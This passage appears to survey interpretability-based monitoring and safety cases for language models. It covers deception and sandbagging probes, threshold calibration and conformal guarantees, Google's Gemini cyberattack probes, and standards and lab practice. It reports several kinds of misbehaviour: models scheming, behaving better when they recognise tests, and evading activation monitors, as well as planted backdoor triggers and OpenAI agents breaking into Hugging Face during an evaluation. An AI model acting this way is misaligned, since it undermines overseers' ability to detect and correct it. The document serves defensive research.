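Yoo and Skapars trained probes on role-playing scenarios in Llama 3.1 8B and took the 100 directions along which the activations varied most. A language model read examples from both ends of each direction and rated how well the contrast should carry over to other settings. Yoo and Skapars then restricted the probes to the 19 top-rated directions.

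| Test | All activations | 19 chosen directions | Directions chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that conceal insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Deliberate underperformance on tests | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The selection closed 78% of the gap on the first test but only 25% on the second. The directions with the largest weights in the original probe transferred no better than the full set, so a developer can't use those weights to find the useful directions. The study covers one model and one training dataset.

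### From a ranking to an alarm

An operator has to set a threshold, and a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a useful one exists. Suppose 10% of honest answers score above every deceptive answer and the other 90% score below all of them. The AUROC is 0.90, but a threshold that flags only 5% of honest answers lies above every deceptive score, so the monitor misses all the deceptive answers.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a similar result for monitors that predict whether an AI agent will follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 but detected none of 38 unsafe cases when its threshold was set for 5% false alarms. Two other monitors, set for 10% false alarms, produced 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao had set a minimum of 40 unsafe cases in advance, and so labels the test too small.

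Repeated checks also increase false alarms. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a task with ten independent checks has about a 40% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). When failures are rare, most alarms can be false. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), when 1% of an agent's runs fail, only 6% of the alarms from a detector with a 10% false-alarm rate are correct.

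### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that Google DeepMind used in deploying probes with its Gemini models. The probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google wanted few false alarms, so when choosing thresholds, the researchers weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

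Probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code, with a harmful request somewhere inside. If 20 harmful tokens score 10 each and all the others score −1, the average is almost exactly −1. The probe the researchers selected instead computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest, which is 10 here. The table compares it with an ordinary attention probe, which averages over the whole prompt, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier.

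| Inputs | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 9.98% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks missed | 87.88% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 35.91% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Automated red-teaming attacks missed | 43.39% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.0% | 1.23% | 0.7% |

The new design nearly solved the problem of length but helped much less with the other changes. Using a maximum also risks more false alarms on longer prompts, because they offer more chances for one. One of the other designs flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The researchers picked their probe after comparing results on these test sets, so its figures may be slightly optimistic.

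Kramár and colleagues could also have trained the probe on long prompts, but this would have been 22 times as expensive. A cheaper improvement was to use the probe for the clear cases and send the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either one alone, although the margins of error were wide. Models or users under pressure can still evade activation monitors, and they do not claim to have solved this.

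### A guarantee from ranks

All these results are measurements on particular test sets. Conformal calibration can add a guarantee, and it works with any probe:

1. Collect 999 harmful inputs that played no part in training the probe.
2. Sort them by the probe's score.
3. Set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score, and raise an alarm for every input that scores at least that much.

Now add a new harmful input from the same distribution. It is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order, and the monitor misses it only if it lands in the lowest ten. The probability of a miss is therefore at most 10/1,000, or 1%. In general, for n examples and a target miss rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

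k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

With fewer than 99 examples and a target of 1%, k is 0, so the only safe rule is to raise an alarm on everything.

The guarantee covers misses but not false alarms. A probe that gave random scores would also meet it, by raising an alarm on about 99% of inputs. Many developers calibrate on harmless inputs instead, which limits false alarms but doesn't by itself limit misses, as *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) points out. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from email screening, where calibration cut Claude Sonnet 4's false alarms from 4.0% to 0.8% but also lowered the share of bad emails it caught from 93.8% to 87.5%.

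A developer can limit both errors by letting the monitor abstain. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) develops this use of conformal prediction. Suppose the tenth-lowest of 999 harmful scores is 0.3 and the tenth-highest of 999 harmless scores is 0.6. The system answers inputs that score below 0.3, blocks those above 0.6 and sends the rest to a person. It then answers at most 1% of harmful inputs and blocks at most 1% of harmless ones. A better probe leaves fewer inputs for people to check.

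The 1% is also an average over all the sets of 999 examples the developer might have drawn. For any one set, the true miss rate could be higher, with a 5% chance that it exceeds about 1.6%. Gao uses a stricter rule that accounts for this variation. Under that rule, the developer would have to lower the threshold to the fifth-lowest score to be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 1%. For a 1% limit, the rule needs at least 299 independent examples to set any threshold. One of Gao's tests had only 23, too few even for a 10% limit, so the procedure set no threshold.

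### Exchangeability

The argument from ranks relies on exchangeability, which means every ordering of the old examples and the new one is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, even though each card affects what can come next. Harmful prompts a laboratory wrote in January and prompts attackers send in June are usually not exchangeable, because someone who saw them all could often tell which came later.

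Suppose 20% of the harmful inputs in use are of a new kind that the probe always misses. The guarantee still covers the other 80%, so the overall miss rate can reach

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100% = 20.8%

More calibration examples of the old kind would not reduce it.

A guarantee about the average can also hide a serious weakness even when the inputs haven't changed. If pathogen requests make up 1% of harmful inputs, the monitor could miss every one and still meet the 1% target. A developer can calibrate separately for a group such as pathogen requests, but only if someone has thought of the group and collected examples of it. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can give such a guarantee for every input without assumptions about the distribution.

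*Beyond AUROC* (2026) tested how detectors perform when calibration data differ from real use. When thresholds were set on curated harmless prompts to give 5% false alarms, the rate on real users' prompts exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. Thresholds set on one collection of real conversations worked better on another collection than the curated ones did, though not perfectly. The source of the prompts mattered, since the difference remained when the calibration sets were the same size.

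If the developer knows how the mix of inputs has changed, weighting the calibration examples can correct for it. For example, if long prompts were 10% of the calibration set but are now 50% of traffic, each long example can count five times as much. But weighting can't correct for a kind of input that has no calibration examples.

### Certifying explanations as well as predictions

A monitor can also pass its calibration tests for the wrong reasons. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* proves that measuring predictions can't always reveal this. For example, if one classifier computes the score x and another computes x + 8v, where v is 0 for every test input, the two give identical predictions in every test. They therefore have the same accuracy and the same conformal threshold. If v becomes 1 in use, the second classifier's score rises by 8. In the paper's demonstration,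 accuracy in use was 0.82 for the first classifier and 0.41 for the second. An auditor who reads the weights can see the difference.

The paper therefore proposes a joint certificate with three conditions. The system's predictions must be reliable, its explanations must be faithful to what it computes, and the explanations must be stable. For a linear probe, the explanation can be its list of weights φ. The paper measures how far this has moved from a reference list φ₀ by

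S = 1 − cos(φ, φ₀)

and requires S to be at most 0.20. To keep the total risk of error at 5%, a certifier could allow 2% for the first condition, 2% for the second and 1% for the third, since the chance that at least one bound is wrong can't exceed their sum. If any condition fails, the certificate tells the system to abstain, ask a person or switch to a simpler method.

The conditions detect different problems. In one experiment, researchers trained probes on three fixed language models to predict which Telegram messages people would forward most. From January to May 2026, the share of cases in which the conformal prediction included the right label fell from 92–93% to 85–86%, below the target of 90%. With one model, reducing the training data from 4,000 examples to 300 raised S from 0.06 to 0.28, so the explanation would have failed the test.

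The certificate did less well against deliberate tampering. In one test, the researchers planted a cue in the training data of a simpler classifier, and the cue made it misclassify 88% of the attacker's messages. The classifier's conformal results stayed on target and its measured accuracy rose. S increased from 0.10 to 0.18, which was a useful warning but still under the limit of 0.20. In a similar test on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the explanations did not reveal the planted trigger either, because the audit used only inputs without it. Checking explanations therefore also depends on the choice of inputs, and the conformal parts of the certificate again assume exchangeability or a limited, known kind of change.

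Abstention can still reduce the harm. When the Telegram classifier answered only the 70% of messages that seemed safest to answer, its error rate fell from 29% to 23%, and at 50% it fell to 19%. In the example with the new kind of harmful input, if the system recognises nine in ten of these inputs as unfamiliar and sends them to a person who judges them correctly, the miss rate falls from 20.8% to 2.8%. But the developer can measure this recognition rate only on kinds of input already collected, so it is only an estimate for the next new kind.

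## Interpretability evidence in safety cases, standards and law

A monitor's miss rate, a certified circuit and a proof about one layer are all evidence, but a reviewer also needs an argument connecting the evidence to a conclusion about whether the system is safe enough to use. The developer sets out that argument in a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and aerospace, rail and car makers followed.

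### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this chatbot does not help its users to grow pathogens". Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as a test result. An argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim.

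Suppose a developer has calibrated a monitor to miss at most 1% of pathogen requests. The developer might argue that at most 1% of these requests can succeed, because the system withholds every answer the monitor flags and requests after deployment will resemble the calibration examples. The calibration data cannot establish that resemblance, so the claim could be wrong even if the calibration result is sound.

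Developers sometimes leave out the argument that connects a safety case's evidence to its claims. Feakins and colleagues found a published template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence. A reviewer of such a case can check the test results but can't challenge the premises that link them to the claim, because the case doesn't state them.

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt part of a case a defeater. In the pathogen example, there are three ways to attack the case:

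- **Rebut the claim.** A tester finds a prompt that gets the instructions.
- **Undermine the evidence.** Some of the calibration prompts turn out to be copies of the probe's training data, so the true miss rate is higher.
- **Undercut the argument.** Attackers start using a language that the calibration set lacks, so the 1% no longer applies to them.

Interpretability evidence is especially open to undercutting, because it usually comes from a sample of inputs.

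### A case about deception

Deceptive alignment means that a model behaves well because doing so serves some other goal, and would behave differently if it thought it could get away with it. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists the four claims Apollo will assess. They make a good outline for a safety case, and the last column of the table below adds what studying the model's internals could contribute to each.

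| Claim | Main evidence | Possible use of interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | Training data, rewards and records of changes | Compare features between saved versions of the model |
| Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion | Test transcripts | Check whether the model recognised the tests |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Activity logs | Search for activity that activation monitors flag |
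| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Trials of the monitors on known examples | Detect deception that the written reasoning omits |

The second claim depends on the argument that the model behaved well in tests that resemble real use, so it would also behave well in real use. If the model recognised that it was being tested, this argument fails even if every transcript shows good behaviour.

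Feakins and colleagues cite a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo in which a training method called deliberative alignment reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. OpenAI and Apollo also found that models behaved better when they thought someone was testing them, and that the training made them think so more often. The researchers could not rule out that this awareness caused part of the improvement.

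Feakins and colleagues place interpretability at this point in their own example safety case. One piece of evidence in their diagram is a study of internals showing that the model was aware of being evaluated in fewer than X% of examples. They do not give a value for X because the diagram illustrates the structure of a safety case and does not report an experiment.

Filling in X is difficult. Suppose a probe for test awareness flags 40 of 1,000 test transcripts, and that it has a false alarm rate of 1%. If it catches a share r of the transcripts where the model really was aware, and p is the true share of such transcripts, then

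0.04 = rp + 0.01(1 − p)

If r is 80%, p is 3.8%. If r is only 10%, p is 33%, and the tests are much weaker evidence than they seem. The developer can measure r on transcripts where the model wrote that it was probably in a test, but the probe may be much worse at detecting awareness that the model didn't mention.

Even a correct figure of 3.8% may not be enough. Suppose only 40 of the 1,000 tests gave the model a realistic chance to benefit from deception, and the model recognised nearly all of those as tests. The other 960 clean transcripts would then provide little evidence of how it behaves when it could benefit from deception. The safety case therefore needs the recognition rate for tests that offer this chance, as well as the overall rate.

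Developers can get stronger evidence by suppressing the model's representation of test awareness, rerunning the tests and checking whether it still behaves well. Anthropic did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reported the results in the model's 2025 system card, which describes its safety tests. Misaligned behaviour became more common in some settings, which suggests that the good results had partly depended on the model's awareness of being tested.

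A negative result would be harder to use. If the modified model passes all 1,000 tests, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such tests is below 0.3%. But the argument also depends on the suppression having worked. A reviewer could refute that assumption by showing that another probe can still detect awareness after the intervention, or that the model compensates through other components. If misbehaviour increases instead, the developer should check that an equally large random change doesn't have the same effect, because the intervention may just have damaged the model.

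The interpretability evidence supports one premise, that the model's good behaviour in tests doesn't depend on recognising that it is being tested. It does not address the claims about training and internal use, and the developer would still need realistic tests.

### The assurance community's objections

Feakins and colleagues work on safety assurance at the University of York. Their main criticism of AI safety cases is that most argue only about deployment. In these cases, a developer tests a finished model, finds no serious problem and concludes that it is safe to release. They compare this with aviation, where safety comes from engineering decisions made throughout an aircraft's development, and testing, such as checking how engines cope with bird strikes, is only one of many steps.

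They want a safety case to begin with development and continue until the system is retired. For each hazard, the developer would first try to eliminate it, then reduce its likelihood or severity, and finally record the remaining risk and who accepts it. Without this work, the case can become "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision the company has already made.

On this view, an interpretability study of the finished model comes late. The same tools might be more useful during training, when the developer could still change the data or the rewards in response to a suspicious feature. The trait monitor of Nghiem and colleagues worked this way, though it often gave no earlier warning than the model's behaviour did.

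AI developers can answer part of this criticism, because they discover many of a model's abilities only after training, whereas an aircraft engineer can specify what each component does before building it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* adds that companies often build products on another company's model, which may change without notice. The safety case for such a product can become outdated even if the product's owner changes nothing, so it also needs the kind of retesting that fine-tuning requires.

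Established safety methods are also hard to apply to a model that might deceive. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that engineers first draw a boundary around the system and then argue that it is safe under stated conditions, usually for its intended use and not against adversaries. But a chatbot's normal environment includes users who attack it. A deceptive model would be a worse problem, because the adversary would be inside the boundary and could respond to the tests.

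### What aviation asks for

Aviation authorities use DO-178C, published in 2011, as the standard for airborne software. It assigns software a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. The standard has no separate requirement for explainability because developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They must also account for any code that no requirement calls for.

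At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can affect the result by itself, which engineers call modified condition/decision coverage. Suppose a program deploys a device if X is true and either Y or Z is true. Engineers can show Y's effect with two tests that keep X true and Z false and change only Y. This resembles a causal experiment in interpretability, except that the engineer can read all the conditions in the code.

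These rules lose most of their value when applied to a neural network. A typical layer runs the same multiplications and additions on every input, so a few tests can execute every line of code regardless of what the network has learned. No single weight corresponds to a requirement either. A circuit could in principle connect a requirement to the components that carry it out, but two analysts may find different circuits for the same behaviour.

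In aviation, DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, already lets developers replace some tests with formal analysis if the method is sound. A verified property of a small collision-avoidance network could fit this approach. Feakins and colleagues doubt that formal methods will work for general-purpose networks, because engineers already struggle to apply them to simpler software.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has written guidance specifically for machine learning. Its 2024 concept paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. According to the paper, engineers and accident investigators need explanations to understand how a system behaves during development and after an incident, while pilots and controllers need timely explanations to help them decide what to do with an output. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on formal specifications for trustworthy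 AI.

In the concept paper, most of the assurance comes from controls on the data, the training process and the verification of the trained model, rather than from explainability. The guidance also allows for cases where developers can't make the model's workings transparent enough. They must then reduce the remaining risk in other ways, such as with an independent monitor or a conventional backup. An applicant with a weak explanation could therefore still have a good case if the backup works.

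Some engineers would give explanations a larger role. In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) argue that explainability lets people audit automated systems and hold them to account. They also warn that an explanation can create a false sense of understanding, and they want tests of whether explanations are faithful and stable.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 13, these systems must be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output and use it properly. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) notes that, according to accompanying guidance, the Act leaves the required level of transparency unclear.

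The technical documentation that Annex IV requires from a provider includes the system's general logic, the main design choices, the testing procedures and results, and any planned changes. The provider must also assess which technical measures people need to interpret the outputs. None of this requires a circuit or a list of features, so a provider could comply with ordinary documentation and tests. A provider who included a circuit would face the question of whether it was "filable", by which Mahale means that most defensible analyses support the same claim.

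Article 86 gives individuals a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of some decisions based on certain high-risk systems. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone and that person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. If asked, the organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

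A rejected job applicant therefore needs an account of one decision, which is close to what interpretability tools already produce, but a certifier needs to know how the system treats every applicant in its scope. A correct explanation that the system rejected someone for lacking a licence can help that person challenge the decision, but it doesn't show that the system won't reject the next applicant because of their age.

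These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, delayed them. The National Law Review reported that month that they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval.

US financial regulation has been more specific. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* describes 2023 guidance in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rejected generic reasons for refusing credit. A lender that used data on a customer's spending had to identify the behaviour that led to the refusal. Such a rule makes an unfaithful explanation a legal problem, because the lender could give the customer a plausible reason that the model never used.

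### What a mechanistic audit would need

Neither aviation guidance nor the AI Act explains how to judge a circuit. *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), sets out eight requirements for doing so. They follow an audit through four stages:

1. Experts in the field where the system will be used define the safety properties.
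2. Technical auditors locate the relevant circuits and validate them.
3. Someone translates the explanations into the experts' terms and estimates how much they cover.
4. If the audit leads to a correction, the auditors check that it persists and look for side effects.

In a medical system, for instance, doctors might require that a diagnosis depend on the scan and not on which hospital took it. The auditors would look for a circuit that carries information about the hospital and tell the doctors what share of diagnoses their explanation accounts for. If the developer removed the circuit, the auditors would check whether the dependence on the hospital came back after further training and whether diagnoses became less accurate.

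According to the paper, current methods fail at two essential tasks, locating circuits automatically at scale and translating them faithfully into the experts' concepts with measured coverage. The second failure is particularly serious for a safety case because a partial explanation can seem complete. For example, if researchers find a circuit that uses the hospital's identity, but the explanation accounts for only 60% of diagnoses, the remaining 40% might depend on the hospital through another route.

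Seth and Sankarapu propose starting smaller, with a pilot of two to three years. Outside evaluators already write reports on models that laboratories give them access to. In the pilot, these reports would also include narrow, reproducible findings about the model's internals, each tied to a particular claim. Seth and Sankarapu call the proposal "a hypothesis to test, not a guarantee", and acknowledge that earlier auditing research had unusually favourable access to the model.

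### What laboratories do now

OpenAI has moved quickly towards safety cases since July 2026, when its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

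The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, not deployment, and cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should track whether models recognise tests and should set thresholds that block a training run. Evidence about test awareness could matter most here, because a threshold based on what the model writes would miss awareness that doesn't appear in its output.

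Senior staff would have to approve a run, and colleagues would write down in advance how it might go wrong. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz welcomes the list but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The list can only address risks that someone thought to include.

By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to release. OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that a single failure does not necessarily lead to harm. During training, when the company has less confidence in a model's alignment, it relies more on isolation and monitoring.

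Part of the monitoring already uses the model's internals. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers read the activations at every token the model generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

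This is a sensible use for an imperfect probe. A false alarm normally means more work for an investigator, so OpenAI can set a lower threshold than if the probe blocked answers automatically. But investigators can examine only the problems that the activation classifiers flag, and the classifiers' miss rate on new kinds of misbehaviour remains uncertain.

The whole monitoring system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. British safety regulation requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a company may stop adding protections only when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Under this rule, a developer who left out activation monitoring would have to show that its benefits were too small to justify the expense, which requires measuring what it catches that other monitors miss.

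OpenAI has also brought in outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Transluce will look for gaps in its alignment tests. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse models during training. It will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish findings.

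This is closer to third-party attestation than a laboratory's self-assessment is, but the access has limits. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale. She objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

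Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how such limits affect its conclusions, so readers of the final report would at least know about some of the missing evidence.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against making safety cases the main way to slow AI development. He writes that nobody knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under strong pressure to approve. Companies could then continue as before, with the reviewers' approval. He adds that blocking deployment doesn't prevent other harms, such as the theft of research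 that helps someone else build a dangerous model.

His objection is strongest against a system in which reviewers have to reach a decision and approval is the default. If the developer had to withhold the model whenever the argument was incomplete, the lack of a compelling case would stop the release. Westover's point about pressure would still apply, because someone would have to enforce that rule.

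### Three views of interpretability's role

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most ambitious case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He hoped that by 2027 interpretability would reliably detect most problems in a model, much as a brain scan can reveal a disease. His best argument is that examining a model's internals could serve as an independent check, as long as developers don't also train the model to pass it. Good results on behavioural tests partly reflect training, because developers train models to do well on them.

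An Anthropic exercise from the same year gives this view some support. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed. But the successful teams knew there was something to find. They could also search both the training data and the activations, so the exercise doesn't show that interpretability alone would have been enough.

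The evidence from 2026 makes reliable detection by 2027 seem unlikely. Deception probes can drop from near-perfect results to chance when the style of the answers changes, and sparse autoencoders can lack the relevant feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) warns that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. A scan that finds no problems could be worse than no scan if a reviewer dropped other protections because of it.

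Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that no known method, including interpretability, can reliably rule out deception in a very capable model, and that developers should therefore combine several methods. If a probe and a text monitor each miss 20% of deceptive actions, and their misses are independent, only 4% get past both.

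Google's results with Gemini fit this view, since the probe and the language model together made fewer errors than either did alone. The weakness is the assumption that the monitors fail independently. If both miss the same actions, the combined miss rate is still 20%. A model that recognised tests and left its plans out of its written reasoning would weaken both red teaming and text monitoring. To measure how well the layers work together, a developer needs to test them all on realistic examples of deception, but most existing examples come from models told to lie.

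Other researchers want interpretability to supply guarantees about an isolated mechanism on a stated set of inputs. They would prove, for example, that no request in the set can reach a tool without first activating a particular check, but would not try to prove that a model never deceives anyone. This avoids much of the trouble with competing explanations, because a complete search would find any other route to the tool.

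Hadad and colleagues showed that such proofs are possible by certifying circuits, but their largest network had 72 components. In language models, proofs so far cover single layers and small sets of activations, and they don't yet combine into a proof for a whole model. As with Guaranteed Safe AI, a proof is also only as good as its specification. Bounded proofs suit a small part of a system with well-defined inputs, such as a classifier that decides whether an agent may delete a file. They are poorly suited to ruling out deception, because nobody can list all the situations in which a model might have a reason to deceive.
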